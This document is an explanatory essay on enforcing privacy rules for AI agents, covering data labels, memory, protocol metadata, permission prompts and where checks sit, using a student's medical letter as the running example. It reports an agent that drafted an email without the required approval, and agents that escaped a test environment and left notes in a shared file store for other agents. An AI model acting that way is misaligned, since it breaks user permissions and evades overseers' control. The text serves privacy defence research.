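| Firewalls (GPT-5, travel) | 88.5% → 7.8% of extraction attempts succeeded | 96.6% → 95.6% of required goals |

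The tests differ too much to rank the systems, but they suggest that an agent can still be useful when software enforces the rules, especially if the software can offer a vaguer or shorter version instead of refusing.

### Paraphrase and inference

Labels can cover sensitive text that a search for sensitive words would miss. The sentence "She cannot sit a three-hour exam while on her new medication" may share no phrase with the neurologist's letter, but it inherits the letter's label if the agent had read the letter before writing it.

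The drawback is that harmless sentences inherit the restriction too. *GIF* (2026), a paper on measuring these flows, says that a language model mixes instructions, private data and earlier outputs in one continuous calculation, so there is no obvious point at which to separate their labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result "label explosion", in which every piece of data eventually carries every label. In Dana's case, Sam's restriction would apply even to an email that said only "Thank you for your help" if the agent had recently read his message.

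Researchers have tried to make labels more precise. Costa and colleagues describe work by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which sources influenced an answer, then regenerates the answer from those alone. *GIF* estimates how much information passes from each input to the output, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests graded labels that record such amounts. But the amount of information does not measure harm, since a single word about Sam's illness matters more than a page of exam regulations.

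FlowSeal instead relies on a second model to decide whether a text reveals anything protected. This makes the agent far more useful. When Shim and colleagues replaced the checker with a rule that blocked everything sent to unfamiliar recipients, the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell to zero. But the guarantee again depends on a model's judgement, and the checker most often fails by missing a paraphrase. Its task is at least easier than the agent's, since it only compares two texts and nobody can talk to it.

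An agent's choice of action can reveal private information. If Dana's agent contacts an epilepsy charity straight after reading the letter, the charity can guess why, even if the message contains nothing from the letter. FIDES does not prevent such indirect flows. Preventing them would mean blocking almost every action visible to outsiders once the agent had read something private, which Costa and colleagues judged too restrictive.

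Recipients can also infer more than they are told, as the lecturer might from a request about flickering lights. Making each detail vaguer does not fully solve this. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that someone's region, family structure, allergies and travel dates may together identify them, even if each is imprecise. Their filter treats details one at a time and does not calculate what the whole set reveals.

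Software can enforce subtler rules when the data is in a database. *Data Flow Control* (2026) describes policies on how an agent may transform records, and the database enforces these policies without a language model. In one example, ordinary accounts cannot release information about receipts unless the result combines data from at least two users. A university could write a similar rule for an agent that reports how many students got exam extensions, preferably with a higher minimum than two. Software can enforce this rule because it can trace each total back to the rows it came from, which it cannot do for a paragraph in an email.

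### Rules for memory

These protections can fail if an agent saves a fact to memory without its label. If the agent stores "Dana had a seizure in February" as plain text, six months later it has no way to tell that the fact came from a medical letter that only two parties may read.

*Beyond Disclosure* says that to respect contextual integrity, a memory system has to keep the context in which someone provided the information, test whether each later use suits that context, and restrict transfers to other contexts unless they are separately justified. Many systems instead retrieve whatever seems relevant to the current conversation. Relevance is a poor test of whether a use is appropriate, because Dana's seizure is highly relevant to a life insurance application.

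The paper's main example shows why a list of permitted readers is not enough. A cancer survivor, X, has a legal right not to tell insurers about a past diagnosis. X tells a chatbot that they fear the cancer will return, and later asks it for help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot drafts answers that never mention cancer but refer to regular hospital visits and a "health-related" career break. X submits them, and the insurer's software rates X as a higher risk.

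A label that allowed only X to read the notes would not have prevented this, because the chatbot showed its draft to X, who then sent it to the insurer. A rule about purpose could have helped by keeping notes from a conversation about fear out of a financial form. Memory therefore needs to store why someone shared a fact as well as who may see it. Users would also need a way to approve new purposes, since Dana might want her agent to consider her epilepsy when it plans a holiday.

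It would also be better to choose the recipient before retrieving any notes, and then retrieve only notes that the recipient may see. If the software retrieves a restricted note before checking the recipient, that note may restrict everything the agent writes afterwards.

These rules have to cover every place an agent can write, not just the official memory feature. *Beyond Disclosure* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that had got out of a test environment left notes in a shared file store, where agents working on other tasks found them. Nobody had designed or authorised this access between tasks. Deletion also needs to reach copies and summaries. A note that says "prefers morning exams" may exist only because of a seizure Dana has since asked the agent to forget. Wang and colleagues' graph of derived data is a good model for this kind of deletion.

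### Do MCP and A2A carry usage terms?

A label would be most useful if the hospital could attach it and every later service could read it. Two protocols already connect many of these services. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a common way to use outside tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different organisations work together.

Both allowed extra metadata in their 2025 specifications, but neither defined a standard field for terms such as "exam support only" or "do not pass on". MCP had an "audience" field, which indicated whether content was for the user or the model but did not cover which outside parties could receive it.

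A company can add its own labels. FIDES puts them in a metadata field on each tool result, with one label for the whole result or separate labels for its parts. The hospital could label the diagnosis and the appointment date differently, so the agent could share the date more widely. FlowSeal and GAAP (the system that asks users before it discloses private data) intercept MCP calls, so a deployer can introduce such rules without waiting for hospitals and universities to change their software.

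But one company's labels are of little use to another without a shared vocabulary. The hospital's software would have to determine which mailbox "disability office" refers to, and whether a temporary assistant who reads that mailbox counts as part of the office. The recipient's software would also have to enforce the label. Even a perfect standard would not help much with Dana's lecturer, who receives an ordinary email and reads it on his phone.

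A standard label could still give the insurer notice that a message is confidential, much like the redisclosure notice that American addiction clinics attach to their records, but enforcement would then depend on the law.

### What a permission prompt can settle

When the labels don't give an answer, most systems ask the user. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* describes one such system, GAAP, which keeps a table of permissions, each covering one item of data and one outside party. If Dana has already allowed her policy number to go to her insurer, GAAP doesn't ask again. She can also allow a disclosure just once or withdraw a permission later. GAAP logs what it discloses.

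These permissions are much better than Matt Robb's "Allow Always", which covered any reply to any buyer. Commercial products have been less precise. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems and tried five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The products mostly either interrupted the user often or let another model approve actions with little explanation.

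In one test, Claude created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". When asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the testers' request. The testers also found that old sessions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept access to folders, with no setting to revoke it. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser. The products may have changed since then, but a user who saw a permission menu could reasonably have expected it to govern what the agent did.

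Michael and Roesner cite evidence that people who face constant requests start to ignore warnings or grant too much. Labels can reduce the number of requests, because the software needs to ask only about actions that the rules do not already allow. Prudentia also tells the agent what the rules are, so the agent can take them into account when it plans. This cut approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a rule that scores each outgoing message by the most sensitive data that earlier steps accessed. A deployer could interrupt Dana only when the score was high.

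A good permission prompt can establish whether Dana wants her insurer to see her medical letter. It should show the exact text, the recipient and the source, because "Allow access to email?" gives her almost no information about what will leave her mailbox.

Asking Dana for permission does not establish whether Sam agrees. FlowSeal is at least designed to send consent requests to the person whose record it is. But Sam might then get a message asking whether a travel insurer may read about his depression, which would alarm him and would be unnecessary if the agent had left him out. And if Dana clicks "yes" to a confusing question, the log will record her permission but not that she misunderstood.

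### Where the check should happen

The agent runtime is the software that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and stores its memory. FIDES, FlowSeal, Conseca and GAAP all enforce their rules in the runtime, but the services that send data to the agent or receive data from it can also check.

| Place | What it can control | What it cannot control | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source service | What the agent receives | Later combinations and recipients | University portal releases exam dates without grades |
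| Agent runtime | Combinations, memory and outgoing messages | What recipients do, or what its owner does | Software blocks Sam's message from the insurance claim |
| Recipient | Storage, later use and redisclosure | What the sender chose to include | Insurer limits the letter to staff who handle claims |

Checks at the source are the most reliable, because an agent cannot leak data it never received. If the hospital offered a short certificate stating that Dana could not sit exams until 14 March, her agent might not need the neurologist's letter. But the hospital cannot anticipate every task a patient will give an agent, and a portal that released only certificates would be useless to a patient who wanted a second opinion.

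Of the three, only the runtime has access to Dana's letter, her grades, Sam's message and the address on the outgoing email all at once, so it is the best place to stop most mistakes. But once the email arrives, only the recipient can limit what happens to it.

But the runtime normally belongs to the deployer, and its protections depend on the deployer wanting them to work. Michael and Roesner found that all but one of the 21 systems they reviewed treated the agent and its provider as benign. The exception was GAAP, which also accounts for the risk of private data reaching the provider's servers. Costa and colleagues' main example checks labels before a tool call but not before text goes to the language model, so Dana's letter could reach the model developer unchecked in flow 4. They note that a deployer could add a check before text goes to the model.

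A company could copy Sam's message from its own memory store to train a model without triggering the check, and it could change the labels in a software update. Dana would have the same power over Sam's message if she ran the agent on her own laptop. The label can protect Sam from an agent's mistake, but to be protected from whoever runs the agent, he needs someone he can hold responsible.
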